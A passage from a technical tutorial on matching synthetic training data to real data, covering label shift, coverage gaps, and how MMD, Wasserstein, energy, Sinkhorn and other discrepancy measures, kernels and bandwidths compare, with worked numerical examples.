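provided that the features differ less than the labels do. Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For proportions of 50% and 90%, the squared distance between the labels is 0.147, so with perfectly matched features this bound gives only 0.073. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. For imperfect matching, Zhao and Gordon also give a version that subtracts the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two feature distributions give to any event. If that distance is 0.1, the errors still sum to at least 0.3.

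The same argument works with MMD if the learner is smooth. Suppose the learner outputs a probability of "positive" that, as a function of the features, has kernel norm at most B. Its average outputs on real and synthetic data then differ by at most B × MMD, so its errors on the two datasets sum to at least 0.4 − B × MMD. With B = 5 and an MMD of 0.01, that sum is at least 0.35. Smoothness guarantees a large total error here, although it helped in the upper bounds on real error. The two results are compatible because the upper bounds assume that real and synthetic data share a labelling rule, and on these features the rules differ.

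The matching itself causes the error. If the classes are easy to separate, a learner can classify both datasets perfectly whatever their class proportions. But if 90% of the synthetic data and 50% of the real data are positive, the encoder can match the two only by placing four fifths of the real negatives among the synthetic positives. *Mind the Class Weight Bias* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways training can reduce MMD. It can make each class look alike in the two datasets, or it can preserve the synthetic proportions by putting real inputs in the wrong class.

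A generator can reproduce the real inputs exactly and still label them wrongly. If half of the real examples are positive but 90% of the generated ones are, at least 40% of the generated labels are wrong.

#### Matching class by class

The remedy is to match the features within each class and let the class proportions differ. If the match is exact, the learner's error rate on each class is the same for real and synthetic data. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the overall errors on real and synthetic data then sum to at most twice the synthetic error on the worst class. If no class has more than 5% error, the sum is at most 10%, even if a class makes up 50% of one dataset and 90% of the other.

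Doing this directly takes labelled real examples of every class. If the real proportions are known, the simplest fix is to generate each class in those proportions. Otherwise, one can weight each synthetic example by the real share of its class divided by the synthetic share, and match the weighted synthetic features to all the real features together. In the example, positives get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and negatives a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Yan and colleagues put such weights into MMD:

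MMD_w² = ‖ Σ α(c_i) φ(y_i) / Σ α(c_i) − (1/N) Σ φ(x_j) ‖²,

where α(c_i) is the weight for the class of the synthetic example y_i and N is the number of real examples x_j. They estimate the real proportions by counting the learner's predictions on unlabelled real inputs, and then alternate between updating the weights and training the learner.

Estimating the share of positives in real data by counting predictions gives a biased answer if the learner makes mistakes. Suppose it recognises 95% of positives but also labels 20% of negatives as positive. If half of the real data are positive, it labels 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 57.5% of them as positive. Tachet des Combes and colleagues correct for this using error rates measured on synthetic data. In this example, their method solves 0.95π + 0.20(1 − π) = 0.575, where π is the share of positives in the real data, and gives the correct value,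 π = 0.5. With many classes this becomes a system of linear equations, which they solve approximately because exact solutions are unstable in small samples.

The correction needs no real labels, but it assumes that the learner makes the same errors within each class on real and synthetic data, which the matching is supposed to achieve. It also can't detect flipped labels. In the number-line example, both classes make up half of each dataset, so the method would give every example a weight of 1 and show no problem.

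Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the idea on VisDA, a benchmark with computer-rendered training images and real test photographs. Their main matching method was adversarial, meaning that a second network learns to tell synthetic features from real ones while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. They ran it on the original data, where the class proportions are similar, and again after discarding 70% of the synthetic images in half of the classes. The figures are accuracies on real photographs, in per cent.

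| Training method | Similar proportions | Skewed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| Matching | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| Matching with estimated weights | 63.5 | 60.2 |
| Matching with true weights | 64.2 | 62.1 |

Skewing the proportions cut the benefit of matching from 13.5 points to 3.8, and the estimated weights restored most of that benefit. With an MMD-based method, the weights added 0.6 points on the original data and 6.5 on the skewed data. All these figures are based on the best test accuracy reached at any stage of training, which a practitioner could not identify without real labels.

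A further test on handwritten digits shows that most of the harm came from the matching loss. With skewed proportions, ordinary matching reached 83.2% accuracy. Applying the true weights only to the classification loss raised this to 84.5%, and applying them only to the matching loss raised it to 94.4%.

More matching can also increase error. When Zhao and colleagues used adversarial matching to transfer among three datasets of digits, accuracy on the new dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, although training accuracy kept improving. Zhao and Gordon found a similar trade-off in US census records, where 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned at least $50,000 a year. As they increased the weight of the matching penalty from 0.1 to 50, the sum of the two groups' errors rose from 0.278 to 0.360.

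### The synthetic data miss part of the real data

A generator may leave out some real cases even when it produces the right labels in the right proportions. The direction of the mismatch matters, as the simulated instrument shows. If the real data follow P = N(0, 1) and the synthetic data follow Q = N(0, 4), the ratio of the real density to the synthetic density is 2 exp(−3x²/8), which is at most 2. Any learner's real error is therefore at most twice its synthetic error, even if the learner isn't smooth.

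If the simulator produces N(0, 1) and the real data follow N(0, 4), the ratio of real to synthetic density grows without limit in the tails. A learner that is wrong on every reading beyond ±3 and right on the rest has a synthetic error of 0.27% and a real error of 13%. MMD is symmetric, so it stays the same if the two distributions are swapped, and it does not distinguish a simulator that covers too much from one that covers too little.

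Odunlami and colleagues turn this into a theorem about learning. They assume that P and Q share a labelling rule, and they measure excess error, the difference between the learner's error and the lowest error any classifier could achieve. If the density ratio is bounded, then as the synthetic training set grows, the excess error falls at the same rate on real data as on synthetic data, up to a constant factor. In their bound the rate is n^(−1/4) for n examples, down to a floor that depends on how well the model class can represent the true label probabilities. If the ratio is unbounded but its average square under Q is finite, the rate slows to n^(−1/8).

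These conditions fail if Q gives zero probability to cases that occur in reality. The learner's behaviour on those cases has no effect on its synthetic error. Odunlami and colleagues consider a classifier that follows the best rule wherever Q produces data and does the opposite everywhere else. If the model class is flexible enough to come within ε of this classifier, it contains a classifier whose synthetic error is within ε of the best possible and whose error on the uncovered real cases is within ε of the worst possible. More synthetic data would not help, since the classifier they consider differs from the best rule only on inputs that the generator never produces.

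If the uncovered part is 1% of the real data, it adds at most one percentage point to the overall error, though the learner may be wrong on every case in it. If P and Q do not overlap at all, the real error can be close to 100%.

#### Wasserstein distance and MMD

Two distributions can be disjoint and still very close. Suppose that real readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the synthetic readings are the same values rounded to three decimals. Rounding moves each reading by 0.00025 on average, so the Wasserstein distance W₁ is at most 0.00025. But a real reading has zero probability of falling exactly on a three-decimal value. A classifier that gives the right label at those values and the wrong one everywhere else has 0% synthetic error and 100% real error. Rounding to more decimals would make W₁ arbitrarily small, but a classifier with these error rates would still exist.

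A small MMD gives no more protection against such a classifier than a small W₁ does. With a Gaussian kernel, the distance between two points' feature vectors is at most the distance between the points divided by the bandwidth σ, so MMD ≤ W₁/σ. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the MMD between the real and the rounded readings is at most 0.0025. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) states more generally that Wasserstein distance controls MMD whenever the kernel's feature map cannot change faster than some fixed rate. The kernel-norm bound still holds, but only because the classifier's loss jumps at every three-decimal value and so has infinite norm.

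A Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change, rules out such jumps. Suppose the learner's log-odds change by at most L per unit of distance. If it gives 99% probability to the right label at a synthetic input, its log-odds there are 4.6, so its prediction cannot flip within a distance of 4.6/L. The true log-odds can also change only so fast, so the true label cannot flip nearby either. Each synthetic input that the learner classifies correctly is therefore surrounded by a ball in which it also classifies real inputs correctly. Odunlami and colleagues prove that the excess real error is at most the probability that a real input lies outside all of these balls. A learner with 99% confidence in the right label at every three-decimal value could misclassify the unrounded readings only if L were above 9,000.

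They also prove a version that bounds the excess real error, up to a constant, by the square root of the sum of three terms: the floor from the model class, a sampling term, and W₁ multiplied by a constant that grows with the Lipschitz limits. Lowering the limit on the learner's slope shrinks the last term but raises the floor, because a smoother learner may be unable to represent the true rule.

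This positive result does not carry over to MMD so easily, because a small MMD does not guarantee a small W₁, particularly if the synthetic density has fine ripples. For example, if a density spread over many bandwidths has a ripple with a wavelength of two bandwidths, halving the wavelength halves W₁ but reduces a Gaussian-kernel MMD by a factor of about 1,600. The reinforcement-learning paper bounds Wasserstein distance by MMD using a result from Vayer and Gribonval's *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (2021). That result requires regular densities. It is doubtful that photographs have such a density, since they are usually thought to lie near a thin, low-dimensional part of pixel space.

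### Worst cases and ordinary training

Odunlami and colleagues tested how often these failures occur, first with points in the plane. When the synthetic points filled a disk and the real points formed a ring inside it, training on either source converged at a similar speed, but results with few synthetic examples varied much more between runs. They then started from identical distributions and shifted the synthetic points. Shifting them across the decision boundary removed one class from the training set, and the error on real data jumped to chance level. At a shift of 0.225, the best runs still reached the lowest possible error, while the worst did no better than chance. Shifting the points along the boundary kept both classes, and the typical run's error stayed well below chance level even when the synthetic and real points no longer overlapped, but runs varied widely.

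The image experiment used 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and the captions served as prompts for four generators. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the whole set, and HunyuanImage 3.0 recreated 1,000 photographs, making 32,200 synthetic images. The real and synthetic images could be separated almost perfectly, which suggests that the two distributions hardly overlap, since perfect separation is possible only if they do not overlap at all.

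They trained the bad classifier, the one with at most 0.5% synthetic error and 99.25% real error, on correctly labelled synthetic images and real photographs deliberately given wrong labels. The network could fit both sets because something in each image, perhaps its fine texture, distinguished synthetic images from real ones. If the two sources had overlapped much, the right and wrong labels would have conflicted and no network could have fit both.

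The worst case shows that low error on synthetic images does not by itself rule out high error on real ones. It doesn't show that training on synthetic images alone would produce such a classifier, and Odunlami and colleagues think it almost never would. When ordinary training avoids these classifiers, it does so because of the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser, and nobody can fully explain why these work so well.

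The 90 ordinarily trained architectures are the best evidence that they usually do. But a high correlation doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two errors. The highest correlation, 0.92, was for Qwen-Image, yet in the experiment of Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, a network trained in the ordinary way on Qwen-Image pictures reached only 9.9% accuracy on real data. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, since a caption for each photograph preserves much more of the real variety than a class name does.

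Unlabelled real data can sometimes expose a bad classifier. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from their bound that P and Q may be far apart as long as the learner treats them as close and has low synthetic error. The deliberately built classifier does not meet this condition because it labels a photograph of a lion and its recreation differently. Comparing its predictions on such pairs would reveal the fault without any real labels. But the comparison works only if each pair shares a label, and a learner trained on flipped labels would pass it perfectly.

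## Choosing the measure, the feature space and the kernel

Matching synthetic data to real data requires choosing a measure of discrepancy, a space in which to compute it and, if the measure is MMD, a kernel and a bandwidth. Each choice affects which differences between P and Q count, and by how much.

### Two faulty simulators

The simulated instrument produces readings from N(0, 4) where the real readings follow N(0, 1). Call it the wide simulator. A second simulator gets the mean and variance right, but its readings bunch around whole numbers. Its density is the real density multiplied by 1 + cos 2πx, which doubles the density at 0, ±1 and ±2 and makes it zero at ±½ and ±1½. These are the values of several common measures for the two faults, computed from the exact distributions:

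| Measure | Wide simulator | Bunched simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Fréchet distance | 1 | 0 |
| CORAL | 9 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance W₁ | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Squared energy distance | 0.18 | 0.007 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.094 | 0.0000006 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| KL divergence | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy of the best possible discriminator | 66% | 66% |

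The measures rank the two simulators differently. W₁ is one eighth as large for the bunched simulator as for the wide one, while KL divergence is about twice as large. The Fréchet distance does not detect the bunching. The MMD ranking reverses when the bandwidth changes from 1 to 0.1. None of these rankings is wrong, because the excess width will hurt a learner that decides by the size of a reading, while the bunching will hurt one that uses the decimals.

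### How the measures work

The Wasserstein distance W₁, which appeared in some of the bounds on real error, is the case q = 1 of

W_q(P, Q) = min ( E ‖x − y‖^q )^(1/q),

where the minimum runs over all transport plans, that is, all ways of pairing real points x with synthetic points y. If Q is a copy of P shifted by some distance, W_q equals that distance exactly. For two samples of n points, finding the cheapest plan takes on the order of n³ log n operations, according to Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences*. It also takes very many samples to estimate W_q well in high dimension.

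In one dimension, the optimal transport plan pairs the smallest synthetic value with the smallest real one, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on, so sorting is enough to find it. The sliced Wasserstein distance uses this by projecting both samples onto many random directions, computing the one-dimensional distance along each, and averaging. But as Bischoff and colleagues point out, most directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to any given one, so a difference along a single direction has little effect on the average. If Q is P shifted by a distance of 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the squared W₂ is 1 and the squared sliced version is 0.001.

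Another way to save computation is to add a penalty to the transport problem:

OT_ε(P, Q) = min ( E C(x, y) + ε KL(plan ‖ random pairing) ),

where C is the cost of moving y to x, for example ‖x − y‖. The penalty favours plans that spread each point over many partners, and a simple alternating procedure, the Sinkhorn algorithm, then finds the best plan quickly. The penalty also introduces a bias, because OT_ε(P, P) is generally not zero. A generator that minimises OT_ε therefore produces a shrunken copy of the real data, and for very large ε it puts all its output at a single point. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, study the correction

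S_ε(P, Q) = OT_ε(P, Q) − ½ OT_ε(P, P) − ½ OT_ε(Q, Q),

which has the same pattern as MMD², a cross term set against two self terms. They proved that for data in a bounded region, and for the usual distance costs, this Sinkhorn divergence is never negative and is zero only if P and Q are identical. As ε goes to 0 it becomes the plain transport cost. As ε grows it becomes an MMD with kernel −C/2, up to a constant factor.

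The choice of C matters more at large ε. If C is the squared distance, the divergence approaches the squared distance between the two means as ε grows, so the wide simulator would score almost zero. A small ε avoids this but takes more iterations. In their timings on three-dimensional points, a Sinkhorn divergence took 20 to 50 times as long as an MMD.

The energy distance needs neither a transport plan nor a bandwidth. Its square is

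D² = 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖.

The energy distance D² is MMD² with −‖x − y‖ in place of the kernel. This function is not positive definite, so it is not itself a kernel, but k(x, y) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖) is. When we put this k into the formula for MMD², the ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ terms cancel, leaving ½D². *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that the link holds in general and in both directions, so every MMD is also an energy distance for some way of measuring distance between points. Because the kernel has no length scale, a change of units multiplies every value of D² by the same factor and leaves the ranking of two generators unchanged.

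Two cheaper measures compare only summary statistics. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, is the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices, ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖², usually divided by a constant. The squared Fréchet distance also includes the means:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ₁, μ₂ are here the ordinary mean vectors and Σ₁, Σ₂ the covariance matrices. This equals the squared W₂ when both distributions are normal. For other distributions it ignores everything except means and covariances, which is why the bunched simulator scores zero.

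The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, E_P log(p(x)/q(x)), compares the densities p of the real data and q of the synthetic data point by point. It is not symmetric, which can be an advantage for synthetic data because, unlike MMD, it penalises missing coverage more heavily than excess coverage. If the real data follow N(0, 4) and the simulator produces N(0, 1), the KL divergence is 0.81, but if the two distributions are swapped, it is 0.32. However, KL needs the densities, which most simulators cannot supply, and Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues note in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (2009) that estimates of it from samples can converge arbitrarily slowly.

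Finally, the measure can be the accuracy of a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real points from synthetic ones. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance. If the real and synthetic data share a labelling rule, then for any loss between 0 and 1, the gap between real and synthetic error is at most TV. An accuracy of 66% therefore limits the gap to 32 percentage points for every learner, smooth or not, provided that the discriminator is the best possible.

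A trained network may fall well short of the best possible accuracy. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to data from a mixture of several normals, where the best possible was 65%. With too few samples or too small a network, their classifier reached only about 50%, which would suggest a perfect match. In high dimensions, accuracy can instead be high even when each coordinate differs only slightly, because the differences add up. If the synthetic data are normal and off by a quarter of a standard deviation in every coordinate, the best accuracy is 55% in one dimension, 89% in 100 dimensions and almost 100% in 1,000.

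### Gradients when the distributions do not overlap

Training needs a measure that falls as the synthetic data move towards the real data. The distributions of real and generated images often hardly overlap, and some measures then give no useful gradient.

Suppose that every real reading is 0 and every synthetic reading is a, with a above 0. W₁ is a, so it has the same slope however far apart the readings are. The squared energy distance is 2a and the squared Fréchet distance is a². CORAL is 0 for every a, because neither set of readings varies. The KL divergence is infinite, and a perfect discriminator has 100% accuracy whatever a is, so neither indicates which way to move. For MMD with a Gaussian kernel,

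MMD² = 2 − 2 exp(−a²/2σ²).

With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, the squared MMD between two single readings has a slope of 1.2/σ when they are one bandwidth apart and 0.00004/σ when they are five bandwidths apart. The gradient never reaches exactly zero as the distance grows, but it becomes too small to be useful in practice.

The energy distance has a milder weakness when the synthetic data form a cloud instead of a single point. In one dimension, its pull on a synthetic reading y is proportional to the share of real readings below y minus the share of synthetic readings below y. If all the synthetic readings lie to the left of all the real ones, the rightmost synthetic reading gets the full pull and the leftmost gets almost none, because repulsion from the other synthetic readings cancels the attraction to the real ones. Feydy and colleagues saw this when they moved clouds of points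 by gradient descent. The outermost points lagged behind under the energy distance, whereas the whole cloud reached the target under a Sinkhorn divergence with small ε.

The next table puts these properties together, for n points from each source with d coordinates each.

| Measure | Cost | Differences it misses | Gradient without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | n² kernel values | Much finer or much broader than the bandwidth | Fades within a few bandwidths |
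| Energy distance | n² distances | None in theory, but fine detail counts little | Yes, but weak for the outermost points |
| Wasserstein | about n³ log n | None in theory, but fine detail counts little | Yes |
| Sliced Wasserstein | n log n per direction | Those confined to a few directions, if d is large | Yes |
| Sinkhorn divergence | n² per iteration | None in theory; depends on ε and C | Yes, most evenly at small ε |
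| CORAL | n d² | Means, and all beyond covariances | None if only the means differ |
| Fréchet distance | n d² + d³ | All beyond means and covariances | Yes |
| KL divergence | Needs both densities | None, but it ignores how far apart points lie | No, it is infinite |
| Trained discriminator | Training a network | Whatever the network fails to learn | None if the discriminator is perfect |

MMD is a sensible default when P and Q already overlap in the chosen space, since it takes little compute and needs no inner optimisation. If they start far apart, the energy distance or a Sinkhorn divergence is safer, at least early in training. A second measure is a useful check, because Bischoff and colleagues found that different distances can rank the same sets of samples differently.

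### The feature space

All of these measures except KL and the discriminator depend on distances or averages in some vector space, and the obvious space for photographs, the list of pixel values, is a poor one. If a picture of a fence with black and white stripes one pixel wide is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel flips, so the shifted picture is as far from the original as any black-and-white picture can be. A uniform mid-grey image is only half as far away. A Gaussian kernel on pixels would therefore score the grey image as more similar to the fence than the shifted copy. Bischoff and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which a white dog and a black dog count as vastly different.

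The usual remedy is to compute the discrepancy on the output of an encoder f. With MMD, this means using the kernel k(x, y) = κ(f(x), f(y)), where κ is, for example, a Gaussian kernel. The early layers of an image network respond to edges, colours and textures, and later layers to object parts such as a dog's nose or an aircraft's wing, so distances between late features correspond better to differences in content.

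But a match in features does not show that the information the encoder discards also matches. An encoder that keeps only the decimals of each reading would make the wide simulator look almost perfect, since the decimals of N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) are both spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. It would make the bunched simulator's error obvious. Rounding each reading to the nearest whole number would have nearly the opposite effect. In both cases, even a characteristic κ and unlimited data would not reveal the hidden error, because the encoder removes the information before the kernel is applied.

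Whether this matters depends on the learner. If the learner is a small classifier on top of the same frozen encoder, its predictions cannot depend on anything the encoder discards. The kernel-norm bound then applies in feature space, as long as inputs with the same features have the same label probabilities in both datasets. If the learner trains from pixels, it can use cues that the matched features omit, so the match would not rule out the deliberately bad classifier of Odunlami and colleagues.

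An encoder can also keep irrelevant detail. Bischoff and colleagues cite work in which resizing and compressing images changed the Fréchet distance between encoder features, so real and synthetic images should go through identical preprocessing. They also report that CLIP's image network gives features that are more consistent in terms of content than those of InceptionV3, the older classifier behind the FID score. A generator trained against one encoder may still learn to reduce the distance between that encoder's features without producing better data.

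The scale of the features is arbitrary too. Multiplying them all by ten multiplies the squared Fréchet distance by 100 and CORAL by 10,000, so values are comparable only when they come from the same encoder. Some kinds of data need no encoder because kernels can work on them directly. For example, a kernel for DNA sequences or text can count the short subsequences that two strings share.

### MMD as a comparison of frequencies

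The Gaussian kernel depends only on the difference x − y. For kernels of this type we can rewrite MMD in a form that explains what the bandwidth does. Bochner's theorem says that a continuous function of x − y is a kernel exactly when it is a mixture of waves with non-negative weights. If the kernel equals 1 at x = y, the weights form a probability distribution Λ over frequencies ω:

k(x, y) = ∫ e^(iω·(x − y)) dΛ(ω).

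The characteristic function of P is φ_P(ω) = E_P e^(iω·x). Its real and imaginary parts are the averages of cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) over the real data. Since x and x′ are independent, the average of e^(iω·(x − x′)) is φ_P(ω) times its complex conjugate, which is |φ_P(ω)|². The three terms of MMD² therefore become

E k(x, x′) = ∫ |φ_P|² dΛ,
E k(y, y′) = ∫ |φ_Q|² dΛ,
2 E k(x, y) = ∫ (φ_P φ̄_Q + φ̄_P φ_Q) dΛ,

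where the bar marks the conjugate. Adding the first two and subtracting the third completes a square:

MMD² = ∫ |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω).

So MMD² is a weighted average, over frequencies, of the squared difference between the two characteristic functions, and the kernel supplies the weights.

For the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, each coordinate of ω follows N(0, 1/σ²). A wide kernel has nearly all its weight on low frequencies, and narrowing it spreads the weight over a broader band. We can check the formula on the wide simulator, where φ_P(ω) = exp(−ω²/2) and φ_Q(ω) = exp(−2ω²). At σ = 1, averaging the squared difference over ω drawn from N(0, 1) gives 1/√3 + 1/√9 − 2/√6 = 0.094, the same value as before.

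Two distributions are identical exactly when their characteristic functions agree at every frequency. Sriperumbudur and colleagues use this to show that a bounded continuous kernel that depends only on x − y is characteristic if and only if its frequency weighting Λ gives some weight to every band of frequencies. They also show that, for such kernels, clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD when their differences lie at frequencies high enough to have almost no weight.

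The frequency form also gives an estimate that takes less computation. *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws L frequencies at random from Λ and averages the squared differences of the two sample characteristic functions at those frequencies. The amount of computation is proportional to L times the number of points, whereas the usual formula uses every pair of points.

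### A bandwidth that hides the difference

The bunched simulator differs from the real instrument almost only at frequencies near ±2π, or about ±6.3, because its readings repeat with period 1. At bandwidth 1 the Gaussian weights follow N(0, 1), and a frequency of 6.3 is more than six standard deviations out. The difference is then practically invisible. For a Gaussian kernel the formula gives, to a very good approximation,

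MMD² = ½ (1 + 2/σ²)^(−½) exp(−4π² / (1 + 2/σ²)).

A small MMD² does not by itself mean that a difference is hard to detect, because the random error in the estimate also changes with the bandwidth. The next table therefore divides MMD² by the standard deviation the estimate would have if both samples, of 100 readings each, came from the real distribution. At the usual 5% level, a test detects the fault about half the time when this ratio is roughly 2.

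| Bandwidth σ | MMD² | Standard deviation of the estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00035 | 0.00063 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0035 | 0.0020 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.0059 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.019 | 0.0086 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0021 | 0.0092 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.0000012 | 0.0079 | 0.0002 |

If the bandwidth σ is too large, the kernel blurs neighbouring clumps of readings together. If it is too small, too few pairs of readings are close enough to inform the estimate. A sample of 100 real readings contains 4,950 pairs, but only about three of them lie within 0.001 of each other, so at σ = 0.001 the estimate depends on a few chance near-matches. The kernel's typical frequency at that bandwidth is about 1,000, which leaves very little weight near 6.3.

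The severity of the two failures depends on the dimension and on how the distributions differ. When σ is small, MMD² between smooth densities in d dimensions shrinks in proportion to σ^d, so halving the bandwidth halves MMD² in one dimension but divides it by about 1,000 in ten. A very wide Gaussian kernel behaves like a linear kernel. If the means differ, MMD² is roughly their squared distance divided by σ², and differences in variance enter only with a factor 1/σ⁴.

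### Kernel shapes

Kernels with the same bandwidth can still weight distances and frequencies differently. The Laplace kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖/σ), and the rational quadratic kernel is

k(x, y) = (1 + ‖x − y‖²/(2ασ²))^(−α).

The rational quadratic kernel is an average of Gaussian kernels with many bandwidths, and a smaller α gives more weight to the extreme ones. For two points five bandwidths apart, the similarity is 0.000004 with the Gaussian kernel, 0.007 with the Laplace kernel and 0.07 with the rational quadratic kernel at α = 1. The rational quadratic kernel therefore gives distant synthetic points a much stronger gradient than the Gaussian kernel does.

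The Laplace kernel detects fine detail better than the Gaussian, because its sharp peak at x = y requires high frequencies. In one dimension, its weight on frequency ω falls off only as 1/ω². At bandwidth 1, its MMD² for the bunched simulator is about 0.007, more than ten thousand times the Gaussian value. The energy distance is similar. Its weight on frequency ω is proportional to 1/‖ω‖^(d+1), as Feydy and colleagues note, so it includes all scales but emphasises the broad ones.

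The linear kernel compares only the means, and Wu and colleagues describe most earlier work on dataset distillation as doing the same. Comparing means is less crude on encoder features than on raw inputs, because the means of 2,048 non-linear features give 2,048 separate comparisons of the inputs. It still misses any difference in how those features vary around their means.

### The median heuristic

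The most common way to set a bandwidth is to pool the real and synthetic points, compute all pairwise distances and take the median. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, explain that a bandwidth in the middle of these distances avoids the extremes at which the kernel loses all information about the data.

They compared the median heuristic with the bandwidth that maximises a test's power, using two one-dimensional normal distributions. When only the means differed and the gap was large, the two bandwidths were almost identical. When only the variances differed, the median was too large. The loss of efficiency was still small in many of the cases they examined. They suspect that in many tasks where P and Q are not well separated, the heuristic gives a larger bandwidth than necessary.

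The bunched simulator is one such case. The median distance between readings is 0.95 (the last row of the table), and a test with that bandwidth would need more than a million readings from each source to reach a ratio of 2. Garreau and colleagues use a slightly different convention, dividing the squared median distance by two before taking the root. This gives a bandwidth of 0.67 and reduces the requirement to about 12,000 readings. The median distance reflects the overall spread of the data, not the scale at which P and Q differ. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2023) makes the same criticism.

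The heuristic can also give a bandwidth that is too small if P and Q are far apart and the sample sizes are unequal. With 1,000 real and 100 synthetic points, about 83% of all pairs consist of two real or two synthetic points, so the median is a typical distance within the real data. If the synthetic points lie many such distances away from the real ones, the Gaussian kernel between the two samples is practically zero, and so is the gradient.

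Published results on the median bandwidth are mixed. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) reports the power of an MMD test of whether two distributions differ by more than a tolerated amount. For two-dimensional normal distributions with 150 points per sample, the power was 33% at the median bandwidth, 90% at 0.3 times the median and 4% at twice the median. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which uses MMD in a method for inferring a simulator's parameters, tried several multiples of the median and found the median itself a reliable default. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) uses the median in all its experiments because it performs well in practice, but acknowledges that its theory does not support the choice. The median is best treated as the centre of a range of bandwidths to try.

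### Several bandwidths at once

One can avoid choosing a single bandwidth by summing Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths. The MMD² of a sum of kernels is the sum of their MMD² values, so a difference that shows at any one bandwidth also shows in the sum. The distances need computing only once, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the computation as b²(d + M) operations for a batch of b points with d features and M kernels. With 2,048 features, five kernels take about 0.2% more operations than one.

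Combining several bandwidths dilutes the signal from the best one. For the bunched simulator, with 100 readings from each source, the ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation is 0.0002 with a single Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance. It rises to 1.1 with five kernels at ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4 times the median, but the best single bandwidth reaches about 5. The three widest kernels add only noise.

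Chatterjee and Bhattacharya reduce this problem by listing the MMD² estimates for each kernel in a vector v and computing vᵀS⁻¹v, where S is the covariance matrix the estimates would have if P and Q were the same. This puts the estimates on a common scale and accounts for the overlap between similar kernels, so a noisy kernel no longer dominates. In their test on images of handwritten digits with added noise, the combined statistic still distinguished digits at noise levels where single-kernel tests failed. The statistic suits testing better than training because S changes with the data.

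### Kernels learned from the data

A more direct approach is to choose the kernel that makes a two-sample test most powerful. For large samples, this means maximising the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation when P and Q differ, a close relative of the ratio in the table above. The choice may be a single bandwidth, a set of weights on several kernels or the weights of a whole network. One common form for a learned deep kernel is

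k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(f(x), f(y)) + ε] q(x, y),

where f is the network being trained, κ and q are Gaussian kernels, and ε is a small positive number. The factor q acts on the raw inputs. Since k contains the term ε q(x, y), MMD² with k is at least ε times MMD² with q, so the kernel stays characteristic even if f discards information.

A valid test requires choosing the kernel on one part of the data and computing the statistic on another. Otherwise the kernel can fit random variation in the sample and make identical distributions look different. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya point out that splitting the data reduces the test's power when samples are small.

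The kernel with maximum power is not necessarily the best one for matching, because it gives most weight to whatever separates P from Q most reliably. For generated images, that may be a faint texture which an ordinary learner ignores. The kernel-norm bound suggests instead choosing a kernel for which the learner's loss is smooth on the scale of the bandwidth and MMD is still clearly above its sampling error. If the learner can be trained several times, the most direct test is to match with a few candidate bandwidths and compare the resulting errors on a small set of labelled real data.

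## Estimating the discrepancy from samples, and what high dimension does to it

Most of the MMD values so far came from exact formulas for P and Q, but in practice one has to estimate MMD from n real points and m synthetic ones. How useful the estimate is depends on the sample size and the dimension, in a way that is easy to get wrong.

### Two estimators

The biased estimator averages the kernel over all pairs, including each point paired with itself:

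MMD²_b = (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_j) + (1/m²) Σ k(y_i, y_j) − (2/nm) Σ k(x_i, y_j).

The unbiased estimator MMD²_u leaves out the self-pairs, so the first two sums run over i ≠ j and their divisors become n(n − 1) and m(m − 1).

In a small example, the real readings are 0 and 1, the synthetic readings are 1 and 3, and the kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth 1. The kernel is 1 for equal readings, 0.6065 at distance 1, 0.1353 at distance 2 and 0.0111 at distance 3.

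| Average similarity | With self-pairs | Without self-pairs |
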